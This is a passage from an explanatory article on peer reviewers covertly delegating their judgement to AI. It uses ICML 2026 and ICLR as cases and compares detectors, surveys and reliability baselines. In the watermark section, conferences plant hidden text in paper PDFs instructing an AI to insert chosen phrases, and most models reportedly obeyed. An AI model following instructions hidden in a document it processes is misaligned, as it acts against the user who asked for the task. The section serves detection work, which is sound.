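# When human overseers quietly delegate to AI: peer review as a test case for oversight that relies on human judges

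## Why oversight relies on human judges, and what it means to delegate

Many institutions keep work honest by having people judge it. Auditors check a company's accounts, examiners mark theses, and scientists review each other's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Auditing, thesis examination and peer review are all oversight institutions, meaning standing arrangements in which appointed people judge others' work and their judgement has consequences. A judge can now get a fluent assessment within minutes from a large language model (LLM), an AI that reads and writes text. Concealed delegation is when a judge hands over part or all of the judging and presents the result as their own.

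Scientific peer review is the case researchers have measured best. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, editors of medical journals judged submissions more or less alone. As Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Detection*, nineteenth-century editors came to admit the limits of their knowledge and began to consult outside specialists. Computer science conferences use the same practice, and their papers often carry as much prestige as journal articles.

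### How a large conference judges papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) met in Seoul in July 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors. The conference had 17,886 reviewers to judge them, along with 1,728 area chairs, the senior members who oversee a paper's reviewers and recommend a decision. It accepted 26.6% of the submissions.

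Authors submitted by late January. Reviewers then bid on the papers they felt able to judge, and the organisers matched papers to reviewers. ICML told each area chair to check that every paper had four qualified reviewers and to get at least three good reviews for each. Authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names. ICML assigned each reviewer around five or six papers, and reviewers had four weeks to complete them.

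ICML's review form asks reviewers to summarize the paper in their own words, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and score its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Reviewers also give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (the reviewer checked the mathematics carefully). The authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and the area chair writes a meta-review, a short statement of the reasons for accepting or rejecting the paper. More senior chairs settle borderline cases. ICML tells area chairs to work from the content of the reviews and not simply from the average score, so what reviewers write can affect the decision as well as the scores they give.

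Many of the nearly 18,000 reviewers are required to serve. For each submission, the authors must nominate one of themselves as a reciprocal reviewer, someone who reviews other papers as a condition of submitting their own, and anyone with four or more submissions must serve in some role. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who fail in their duties may have all their own papers rejected, while the top quarter of reviewers attend the conference free. Reviewers need research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student and two published papers as a primary author. They may therefore be quite junior, and ICML encourages first-time reviewers to find a mentor.

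### What the institution gets from a human judge

The obvious reason to rely on human judges is accuracy. A good reviewer finds a paper's errors and recognises its merits. Accuracy is also the weakest reason to think human judges are irreplaceable, since a model might be better at it.

A panel also depends on its members making different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3%. If all three instead rely on one AI model that misses 10% of such flaws, each reviewer is a third as likely to miss the flaw, but the panel misses it 10% of the time. Human reviewers from one field share blind spots too, so 3% is a best case. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) raises the question of whether a conference would still need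 its second and third reviewers if software handled verification and one human expert judged significance. It would still need them as long as their errors differed from the first reviewer's.

Human judges can also be held responsible. Under ICML's rules, reviewers answer for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that nobody can sanction a current AI system as a profession sanctions its members, and that such a system stakes no reputation on what it writes. But formal responsibility is easy to assign, and Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, is concerned with reviewers who hold it for objections they cannot explain or defend. The institution can then punish the reviewer, but nobody can explain why the paper should be rejected.

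Last, human review keeps knowledge alive in the field, because reviewers learn by reviewing. Respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues named learning the background of a subfield and learning to write better reviews among the goals of the work. Heidari and Mohseni call the larger good "capability retention", a community's ability to go on exercising its skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. Their argument deliberately assumes that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, so better models do not refute it. A natural objection is that science sheds skills all the time without regret. Few researchers, for example, compute by hand what their statistical software computes. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding is a matter of degree and that not every member need understand everything, but they require that the community as a whole can still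 check and contest its claims. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) forecasts a generation of scholars with too little skill to review and no choice but to rely on AI-generated reviews. Nobody has yet measured this effect, but the mechanism is plausible where reviewing doubles as training.

Delegation can help some of these four goods and harm others. A tired reviewer who consults a strong model may write a more accurate review and learn something from it, while the panel loses an independent opinion. An expert who lets the model write the whole review of an easy paper may lose no accuracy but still leave the area chair with nobody to question. Whether delegation is harmful therefore depends heavily on how much the reviewer hands over.

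### From polishing the text to writing the verdict

In a hypothetical paper, researchers claim that their new training method reaches the same accuracy as the standard one in half the time. They tuned the settings of their own method but left the standard method on its defaults, a flaw that a careful reader could find on page seven. A reviewer can use AI at five levels.

In 2026, ICML assigned each reviewer to either a conservative policy, which banned AI use, or a permissive policy, which allowed AI only for understanding papers and polishing reviews.

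| Level | What the AI does for the reviewer | May the reviewer do this under the permissive policy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wording | Corrects the grammar of a finished review | Yes |
| 2. Structure | Arranges the reviewer's points and fills in routine remarks | Partly: no AI outline, but the rule is silent on expanding notes into prose |
| 3. Comprehension | Explains an equation, or summarises the paper | Partly: explanations yes, summaries no |
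| 4. Critique | Lists possible flaws, which the reviewer then checks | No |
| 5. Verdict | Writes the whole review and recommends a score | No |

At level 1 the institution still gets everything it wanted from the reviewer, while at level 5 it gets a model's opinion under a person's name. The levels in between are harder to assess. An AI summary of the invented paper may well repeat the paper's description of a "fair comparison with the standard method", and a reviewer who starts from that summary has less reason to study page seven. The reviewer has then delegated some judgement while using AI only to understand the paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, give a related reason for excluding summaries, which is that the conference wanted to keep human assessment at the centre of the process.

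Informed people disagree about Level 4. Ye would accept a criticism that a model produced, provided that the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from their own understanding of the paper. ICML bans reviewers from even asking a model for criticisms. The disagreement reflects two ideas of what it means to own a judgement, both of which Kim and colleagues found among their respondents. Some think the critical analysis has to originate with the reviewer (provenance), while others think it is enough that the reviewer can personally defend every claim (defensibility).

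The choice between them depends on what one wants to protect. Defensibility secures responsibility, and probably accuracy as well, because a reviewer who checks each suggestion will throw out the bad ones. It does little for independence, because checking a model's suggestions doesn't reveal the objections it missed. Three reviewers can each ask the same model for weaknesses, honestly verify its answers, and all overlook the untuned baseline because the model never listed it. Keeping their errors independent depends on the provenance of their objections, and ICML's stricter rule makes sense on that ground even if every reviewer is scrupulous.

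The rule for area chairs is unclear. ICML's instructions forbid them from using generative AI in their work "in any form", but Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance.

### Is the tool the problem, or the hiding of it?

In Kim and colleagues' survey of 1,486 people, at least 93% of every group would allow AI for at least one reviewing activity, even among reviewers who had not used AI themselves. Support was much weaker for letting AI identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses or assess its originality.

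One response is that concealment is what makes delegation wrong. An area chair reads a review as evidence that a qualified person studied the paper and formed a view. If a model formed the view, that evidence is missing, and a chair who doesn't know this cannot give the review less weight or look for another reader. The authors, meanwhile, spend their reply arguing with someone who may never have held the objection. Even full delegation might do little harm if the reviewer disclosed it. On a hopeless submission, a chair who knows that the review came from a model can glance at the paper and move on. Disclosure is also a matter of fairness, since authors have to stand behind every line of their papers, including the lines an AI wrote, and it is hard to see why reviewers should owe less. On this view, reviewers should declare how they used AI.

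ICML's enforcement fits this reading. In March 2026 it rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 reciprocal reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The chairs objected to the broken agreement and expressly declined to judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Every reviewer also had to affirm on the review form that they had followed their assigned policy, so anyone who used AI under the conservative policy without declaring it also made a false statement.

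The argument is strong on responsibility and on the institution's ability to correct for what it knows. It is weaker on problems that disclosure does not fix. Three openly declared AI reviews still amount to something close to one opinion, although the chair knows to count them that way, and a student who discloses delegating learns no more than one who hides it. Ye adds that a declaration of AI use does not reveal whether the reviewer understood or endorsed the result. Delegation can also stay hidden without anyone breaking a rule. At ICML, only the reviewer could see which policy they were under, and area chairs were told to treat all reviews alike. A chair reading a permissive-policy review could not tell a polished text from a delegated one.

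### How far peer review stands in for other oversight

Peer review is a fair model for this kind of oversight. Nobody watches a reviewer work, so the institution has to infer the effort from the report, and it seldom knows the truth against which to check the reviewer's judgement. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) examined whether reliable evidence is available at decision time for ten criteria that reviewers commonly apply. They found it for only one, the completeness of reporting. For five, including technical soundness and reproducibility, the evidence is partial, and for novelty, significance, fit with the venue and clarity they judge that there is none. They argue that, as a result, chairs can hardly tell a lazy or AI-written review from an ordinary difference of opinion. Auditors' supervisors and heads of grant panels face a similar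 difficulty.

Workload is the third feature. ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. A conference organiser told Chakravorti and colleagues that committee members carry 8 to 15 reviews for a single conference, and that the overload tempts people to use AI. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes having to fit the oversight of 16 papers into working days and weekends. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline AI use often cited workload to Kim and colleagues. More than a fifth of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used AI anyway.

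Other features of peer review do not carry over to other kinds of oversight. Reviewers are mostly unpaid, so a conference has no wages to withhold. Its leverage is over the reviewers' own submissions, and an employer of inspectors has no equivalent. Reviewers also often compete with the people they judge. Wang and colleagues list direct rivalry among the pressures that can lead a reviewer to mark a paper down on purpose, and a rival who delegates to a model out of laziness might even produce a fairer review than one who does this. A professional auditor should have no such stake, so delegating an audit would remove less bias. ICML's reviewers are machine-learning researchers, who know these tools better than most judges do, so how often they delegate is a poor guide to how often a building inspector will.

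### Reliability and validity

It is easy to confuse the reliability of a judge, which is whether another judge would say the same, with validity, which is whether the judgement is right.

In the example of the paper with the untuned baseline, three reviewers miss the flaw and each recommends a 5, "accept". They agree perfectly, but all three are wrong. If a fourth reviewer reads page seven properly and gives a 2, the panel becomes less reliable, but it now has one valid judgement. An institution that tracked only the spread of scores would conclude that its reviewing had got worse.

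AI makes it easier to mistake agreement for accuracy, because judges who consult the same model will tend to agree whether or not the model is right. Wang and colleagues say that agreement does not establish that a review is correct. Official outcomes are not a reliable measure of correctness either. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) detected no alignment between a measure of how well a review reasons and acceptance decisions, meta-reviews or area chairs' flags. That measure is a proxy drawn from the text of the reviews, so the result does not show that the decisions were wrong. Still, a finding that an AI reviewer "matches human decisions" shows only a degree of agreement, and we would still need to find out how accurate the AI and the humans are.

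## Measuring how much of the judging is done by AI

Reviewers seldom disclose that an AI wrote their review, so a conference has to estimate the number of AI-written reviews from indirect evidence. Researchers have four methods: counting telltale words across a pool of reviews, running a detector (a program that estimates from a text whether an AI wrote it) on each review, surveying reviewers anonymously, and using a hidden-instruction watermark, which is hidden text in a paper that tells an AI to include chosen phrases in its output. At ICML 2026 alone, the resulting figures run from 1.5% to 91.5%. Much of that spread arises because the methods differ in what they count (people, reviews or sentences) and in how much AI use qualifies, from any contact with AI to only wholesale copying.

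### Counting words across a whole pool

Some of the first large-scale estimates were based on vocabulary. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference. They found that "meticulous" had become almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence, and "commendable" almost ten times. People use these words too, so a single "commendable" doesn't prove that AI wrote a review, but the excess across thousands of reviews shows roughly how much AI text they contain.

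Liang and colleagues treated the pool as a mixture:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Here P describes how scientists write, Q describes how an AI writes, and α is the share of AI text. The researchers estimated P from older reviews written only by people, and Q from reviews they had an AI write using the conferences' own instructions. They recorded how often each adjective occurred in each set, and used these frequencies to calculate the probability of any sentence x under P and under Q. The estimate of α is the value that maximises the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all the sentences in the pool.

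As an invented example, suppose one adjective occurs in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences, and 2% of the sentences in a new pool. If α is the fraction of the pool's sentences that are AI text, then 0.01(1 − α) + 0.11α = 0.02, so α is 0.1. The real method uses all adjectives at once, and Liang and colleagues tested it on pools of human and AI text they had mixed in known proportions.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that AI had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews, meaning changes beyond spell-checking and minor edits. Across four AI conferences, the share ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%. The study found no significant sign of AI in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews with low self-reported confidence, and among reviewers who never answered the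 authors' replies. This pattern would appear if hurried or disengaged reviewers delegated more, but the correlations cannot establish the cause.

The method cannot show how the AI text is distributed. If a tenth of all sentences are AI-written, one reviewer in ten may have pasted in a whole review, or every reviewer may have pasted in a few lines, and an institution would want to respond very differently in each case. The reference texts also go out of date. Newer models use different words, and people who read AI prose all day may pick up its adjectives, which the method would then count as AI use. The 2024 figures describe reviews from ChatGPT's first year or so and are no longer current, but researchers still use the method. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ICLR reviews up to 2025.

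At least two other figures exist for ICLR 2024. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Latona and colleagues that AI assisted at least 15.8% of the reviews. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained their own detector and classed 7.3% of a sample of reviews as AI-generated. These two figures and the 10.6% could all be right, since the 7.3% counts AI-generated reviews, the 10.6% counts modified sentences, and the 15.8% counts reviews with any AI assistance.

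### Three instruments under one ban

ICML 2026 allows a closer comparison, because Kim and colleagues report results from three instruments under the same ban. They ran one of these, a commercial detector called Pangram, on 800 reviews and weighted the results to represent the whole conference.

| Instrument | What it counts | Conservative policy (no AI) | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Reviews containing the planted phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 | 2.9% of about 34,000 |
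| Survey | Reviewers reporting any AI use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Survey | Reviewers reporting a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Detector | Reviews classed as AI-written or mixed | 47.8% | 63.0% |

The last row suggests that AI contributed to nearly half of the reviews, although the first row alone would suggest that reviewers almost entirely respected the ban.

Part of the gap between 1.5% and 22.5% comes from a difference in units. Agarwal and colleagues report that the 795 reviews the watermark flagged came from 506 reviewers. Roughly 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban, so between 4% and 5% of them had at least one flagged review. Only 51 of the 506 had flags on more than half of their reviews, which suggests that most had pasted in AI output for some papers but not others.

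The rest of that gap remains mainly because a watermark catches only some AI use. It works only if the reviewer gives the paper's PDF to an AI, the AI follows the hidden instruction, and the reviewer copies the output without removing the planted phrases. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, so allowing for those that didn't would raise the 1.5% figure only to about 1.9%. The watermark misses far more because reviewers use AI in other ways. Someone who pastes in a finished draft for polishing never exposes the AI to the hidden text, and someone who asks it questions and then writes the review by hand leaves no planted phrases in it. The technique was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as catching perhaps only the most egregious and careless cases.

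The survey has the opposite weakness, because it counts even trivial use. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using AI, and someone who had AI tidy one paragraph of one review counts as much as someone who delegated every review. Among all reviewers who reported using AI, 73.8% used it to polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to look into related work. So 22.5% is an estimate of the share who broke the rule, and the share who handed over their judgement must be smaller.

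The permissive policy gives a better view of delegated judgement because it allowed reviewers to use AI for polishing and for help with understanding. Of 425 respondents under that policy, 155 (36.5%) reported using AI in a way it explicitly forbade. About a quarter (24.2%) had AI brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases, 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. The policy does not mention using AI to check a paper's technical correctness, so the count leaves out this use, which 40.7% reported. Checking correctness is a large part of a reviewer's job, and counting it as judging would give a figure higher than 36.5%.

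Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented, at 41% of respondents against 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the reported rates of AI use barely changed, to 23.3% under the ban and 35.9% under the permissive policy. But reweighting can correct only for recorded traits, and nobody recorded whether reviewers with something to hide stayed away. The survey also excluded the reviewers ICML had caught. Together, the 165 reviewers who admitted using AI under the ban and the 506 whom the watermark caught make up about 6% of those under it, which is a rough minimum for the share who broke the ban.

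### Why the survey probably understates use

The detector's result is harder to reconcile with the survey. The survey counts reviewers, while the detector counts reviews, and this makes the conflict worse. A reviewer who uses AI on one paper out of five counts in full in the survey but adds only one of those five reviews to the detector's total. If 22.5% of reviewers used AI, at most about 22.5% of reviews should involve it. Even if all of these reviewers used AI on every paper and Pangram flagged every one of their reviews, it would still have to misclassify about a third of everyone else's reviews to reach 47.8%.

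Published tests show no sign of an error that large. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on reviews from 2017 and earlier, and it labelled none of them as AI-written or mixed. When they had an AI polish human reviews, Pangram labelled 74.7% of them as human, so it probably misses most light use.

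Saha and colleagues note that Pangram may have been trained on the old reviews, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Reviewers in 2026 have also read a great deal of AI prose and may write more like it, and no one has a large set of recent reviews known to be free of AI. ICML's ban exempted inadvertent use of AI through search engines or grammar checkers, so a few reviewers could truthfully deny using AI and still submit text that a detector classes as mixed. Together, these problems seem unlikely to explain an error of one in three. More likely, many people who used AI either ignored the survey or did not admit it, though nobody knows how many.

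A randomised comparison shows that the detector responds to real differences in behaviour. ICML randomly assigned some willing reviewers to one policy or the other, and Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group. It classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. Because assignment was random, the gap of 13 points is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use. The watermark's 1.5% against 2.9% is weaker evidence, since most reviewers under the two policies had already expressed different preferences. The gap does not prove that either percentage is correct, however, because a detector that wrongly flagged the same number of extra reviews in both groups would show the same gap.

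### The people who oversee the reviewers

Area chairs also delegate to AI. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 (46.9%) had used it in that role. Kim and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words what they had done, and 72 did. Of those 72, 47.2% had used AI to polish their writing, 45.8% to combine the reviewers' views, 8.3% to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses, and 5.6% to draft part of the meta-review. The respondents are fewer than a tenth of ICML's area chairs, so these percentages are rough.

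A chair who combines the reviews has to decide which objections are serious and which reviewers have misread the paper. The chair may leave these decisions to an AI, even when reviewers have already delegated their reviews to one, and the authors and senior chairs might not find out. Surveys and detectors that cover only reviewers don't measure this use of AI by chairs.

### Two detectors, one conference

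The most widely quoted figure in the field comes from ICLR 2026. The conference publishes its reviews, so outsiders can run a detector on all of them. The pool was 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*). *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 of them, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

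Pangram Labs, which published this count, sells the detector. Emi checked the tool on reviews from 2022. The model, called EditLens, sorts texts into five grades from fully human to fully AI-generated. It wrongly placed about one human review in 1,000 in the "lightly edited" grade and none in the "fully AI-generated" one. That check didn't cover reviews that a person and an AI wrote together, which Saha and colleagues tested. They extracted the key points from human reviews, about 160 words on average, and had an AI expand them into reviews of about 680 words. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these "AI" and only 5.8% "mixed", although the main points had come from a person. The 21% therefore probably includes many reviews in which a person decided what was wrong with the paper and an AI wrote it up.

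Emi argues that reviewers also delegated their judgement to AI, because reviews with more AI-written text gave higher scores. If reviewers had used AI only to reword their own opinions, Emi reasons, the average score should be the same with or without it. The pattern is consistent with delegated judgement, but it would also appear if lenient or less confident reviewers were more likely to use AI.

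The 21% figure is not a rate of misconduct, because ICLR let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, and a detector cannot distinguish disclosed use from concealed use. ICLR's organisers announced that they would use detectors to pick out suspicious reviews and rely on area chairs to find the poor ones among them.

A rival detector gives very different results for the same conference. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks at a review's ideas as well as its wording. It splits the review into separate claims and compares each with the claims in several AI-written reviews of the same paper, on the reasoning that AI models tend to raise the same points as each other, while people raise more unusual ones. Of the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, EditLens classed 24% as AI-generated, 32% as human reviews that an AI had refined, and 44% as human. Sem-Detect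 put the shares at 5%, 61% and 34% respectively.

Known errors explain only a little of the gap between 24% and 5%. Sem-Detect caught 91% of AI-written reviews in its main test, but only about two-thirds when the reviews came from AI models not covered in its training. If it missed a third of them at ICLR, the true share would be no more than about 8%. Most of the remaining disagreement is probably about what "AI-generated" means. If a reviewer types five objections into an AI and submits the polished page it returns, EditLens would tend to class the review as AI-generated because nearly all the wording is the AI's. Sem-Detect would tend to class it as refined, since the reviewer came up with the objections. Duarte and colleagues do not say which program is right, because nobody knows how the reviewers worked.

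The two detectors agree much more closely on whether AI was involved at all. EditLens finds AI involvement in 56% of the sample and Sem-Detect in 66%. The 66% is probably too high, because Sem-Detect classed 35% of human reviews in its test set as refined. Correcting for that alone could lower the figure to about 47%. AI therefore probably had some part in around half of ICLR's reviews. The share that AI wrote from start to finish could be one in twenty or one in four. Anyone citing a single figure for that share should name the detector and explain how it treats a reviewer's expanded notes.

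### Correcting a detector's raw rate

An institution that runs a detector on its own reports can correct the result, provided it knows how often the detector errs. Call the raw rate r, the share of AI-written reviews that the detector catches s, and the share of other reviews that it wrongly flags f. If the true share of AI-written reviews is p, the flags come from two places:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

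Solving for the true share gives:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

At ICLR 2026, a detector flagged 210 of every 1,000 reviews. In tests by Saha and colleagues, Pangram caught between 97.0% and 99.3% of fully AI-written reviews, so we can set s to 0.98. The right value of f depends on how the other reviewers worked. If none of them used AI, f is close to zero, and p is 0.21 / 0.98, or 21.4%. If all of them had an AI polish their text, f is 0.031, because Pangram wrongly labeled 3.1% of such reviews "AI". Then p is (0.21 − 0.031) / (0.98 − 0.031), or 18.9%. In that case, the 189 AI-written reviews in every 1,000 would produce about 185 correct flags, and the other 811 would produce about 25 false ones, for a total of 210. Correcting for both kinds of error changes the estimate by at most two or three percentage points.

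Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 reviewers wrote their own notes and had an AI expand them. Pangram would flag about 93 of those reviews, leaving 117 flags for the other 900. The same calculation then gives between 94 and 120 reviews that AI wrote in full, or roughly half the headline figure. In this example, whether expanded notes count as AI-written affects the estimate far more than the detector's accuracy does. Nobody knows how many ICLR reviewers worked this way, but 100 in 1,000 is plausible. At ICML, 22.8% of respondents under the permissive policy said they had used AI to turn notes or bullet points into full text.

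A detector's accuracy matters more where AI use is rare. If a detector with the same error rates flags 3% of an institution's reports, the formula gives a share just below zero when f is 0.031. Every flagged report could have been written by a person and only polished with AI, so the institution would have no evidence of delegation. The values of s and f also have to come from texts like the institution's own. Sem-Detect fell from 91% to about two-thirds when only the AI models that wrote the test reviews changed. An audit firm or grant agency would do best to measure the error rates itself, using its own reports from before ChatGPT and new ones it generates with current models.

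### Journals and other fields

Most of these figures concern machine-learning researchers, who took up AI early. Shen and Wang also applied their detector to reviews from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. It flagged 8 of 460 reviews from 2024 (1.7%) and 50 of 406 from 2025 (12.3%). Over the same two years, the share it flagged at ICLR rose from 7.3% to 20.0%, so the journal seems to be about a year behind the conference.

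The measured rise in AI use is more trustworthy than the measured level. Shen and Wang used a detector of the same design throughout, trained on reviews from 2021, and it flagged almost nothing from 2022 or 2023. The 12.3% comes from a small sample, and chance alone could put the true rate of flags anywhere from about 9% to 16%. All the AI-written reviews in the training data came from a single model, so the detector may do worse with text from others. Shen and Wang's 20.0% for ICLR 2025 and Pangram's 21% for ICLR 2026 came from different programs, so they don't show that AI use has levelled off.

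Surveys by publishers give higher figures. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. Among early-career researchers the share was 87%. Frontiers argues for wider use of AI in reviewing, so it has an interest in showing that the practice is already normal. IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, found in 2025 that 32% of its respondents had used generative AI as reviewers, compared with 12% in a survey across fields by the publisher Wiley the year before. IOP Publishing suggests that the difference may be due either to differences between the physical sciences and other fields or to rapid growth in AI use over the year.

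IOP Publishing's 32% is a share of people and the 7% to 17% that Liang and colleagues found is a share of text, so the two are not comparable, although IOP Publishing describes its figure as higher. If 32% of reviewers had AI rewrite a third of what they submitted, AI would have rewritten about 11% of the text.

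## Establishing how reliable the human judges were

To judge whether AI has eroded peer review, we need to know how good it was before. If human reviewers already missed most serious errors, an AI that misses just as many has made peer review little less accurate. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) calls the evidence for and against a decline largely anecdotal. The evidence on how human reviewers performed at particular times and places is firmer. Some researchers have measured how far reviewers agree, which bears on reliability, and others have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers found, which bears on validity.

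### How far two reviewers agree

The usual measure of agreement is the inter-reviewer correlation, which is how closely two reviewers' scores for the same paper move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts, all from long before language models. The average correlation was 0.34, which means that roughly a third of the variation in scores reflected agreement between a manuscript's reviewers and the rest came from differences between them.

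Even 0.34 is probably an overestimate. The larger studies reported lower agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tended to be published only when they found high agreement. An average that gives large studies more weight is 0.23. Neither the field nor hiding the authors' names made a detectable difference to agreement.

Grant reviewers agree about as little. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites correlations of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.23 for medical research, although one study found 0.80. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and found mostly small effects.

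Low agreement between reviewers isn't always a fault. An editor who sends a drug trial to a statistician and a clinician wants them to notice different things, so their scores may differ. Bornmann and colleagues cite researchers who regard very high agreement as a sign that some reviewers are redundant.

### Two committees judge the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, tested its whole review process by running it twice on some submissions. The 2014 programme chairs sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees, and they revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees which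 papers had a duplicate.

| | 2014 | 2021 | Random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 | |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0 |

The disagreement rate was as low as 23% mainly because both committees rejected most papers. In 2021, 99 papers were accepted by both committees and another 203 by only one. An accepted paper therefore had about an even chance of being rejected by a different set of reviewers.

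Many of these disagreements were minor. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers, and in 48% of the responses the chairs described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The experiment itself may also have caused some of the disagreement, because some authors put much more effort into answering the committee that had given them higher scores.

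NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, yet agreement barely changed. The 2014 sample is too small to rule out a modest change, but there is no sign that growth alone made decisions more arbitrary. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT was released, so they are the best baseline available for a large conference.

### What averaging several reviews can do

The committees' 0.58 looks much better than the 0.34 for pairs of journal reviewers. But a committee's score is the mean of at least three reviews, and a mean is steadier than a single opinion. The Spearman-Brown formula converts one kind of figure into the other:

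R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two single reviews, k is the number of reviews, and R is the reliability of their mean, which is its expected correlation with the mean of k fresh reviews. The formula comes from splitting the variance of a single score, set to 1, into a part r that reviewers share and a part 1 − r that reflects individual opinion. Averaging k reviews leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the individual part to (1 − r)/k, because independent differences of opinion partly cancel out. R is the shared part divided by the new total, r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

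Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that r is 0.19 for ICLR 2027. With three reviews, R is (3 × 0.19) / (1 + 2 × 0.19), or about 0.41. Six reviews would raise R only to 0.58, and reaching 0.8 would take about 17 per paper.

Applied in reverse, the formula estimates agreement between single reviewers from agreement between committees. The correlation of 0.58 between NeurIPS committees in 2021 implies a correlation of about 0.31 between single reviewers if each committee averaged three reviews, or about 0.25 if each averaged four. NeurIPS reviewers therefore agreed with each other about as much as the journal reviewers did.

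All of this assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and the 2014 data suggest they were not. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. Quality and individual opinion had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27. With leniency removed, two reviews of a paper should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But 0.50 applies to single reviews, and the formula gives 0.75 for committees of three. Reviewers thus seem to have agreed more with members of their own committee than they would have with outsiders. This would happen if reviewers read each other's comments and adjusted their scores, and it could also happen if they all consulted the same AI.

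### Five years of ratings at ICLR

NeurIPS has not published a two-committee experiment since 2021, so evidence on whether reliability has changed since AI arrived has to come from ordinary ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to ICLR's public first-round ratings, which reviewers give before most of the discussion. The model assumes that each review measures a paper's quality with a random error. If the reviews of one paper scatter widely while the papers' averages lie close together, the model gives a low correlation.

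| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Correlation between two readings of a paper | Accepted list that a rerun would return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56.4% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54.3% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52.4% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47.0% |

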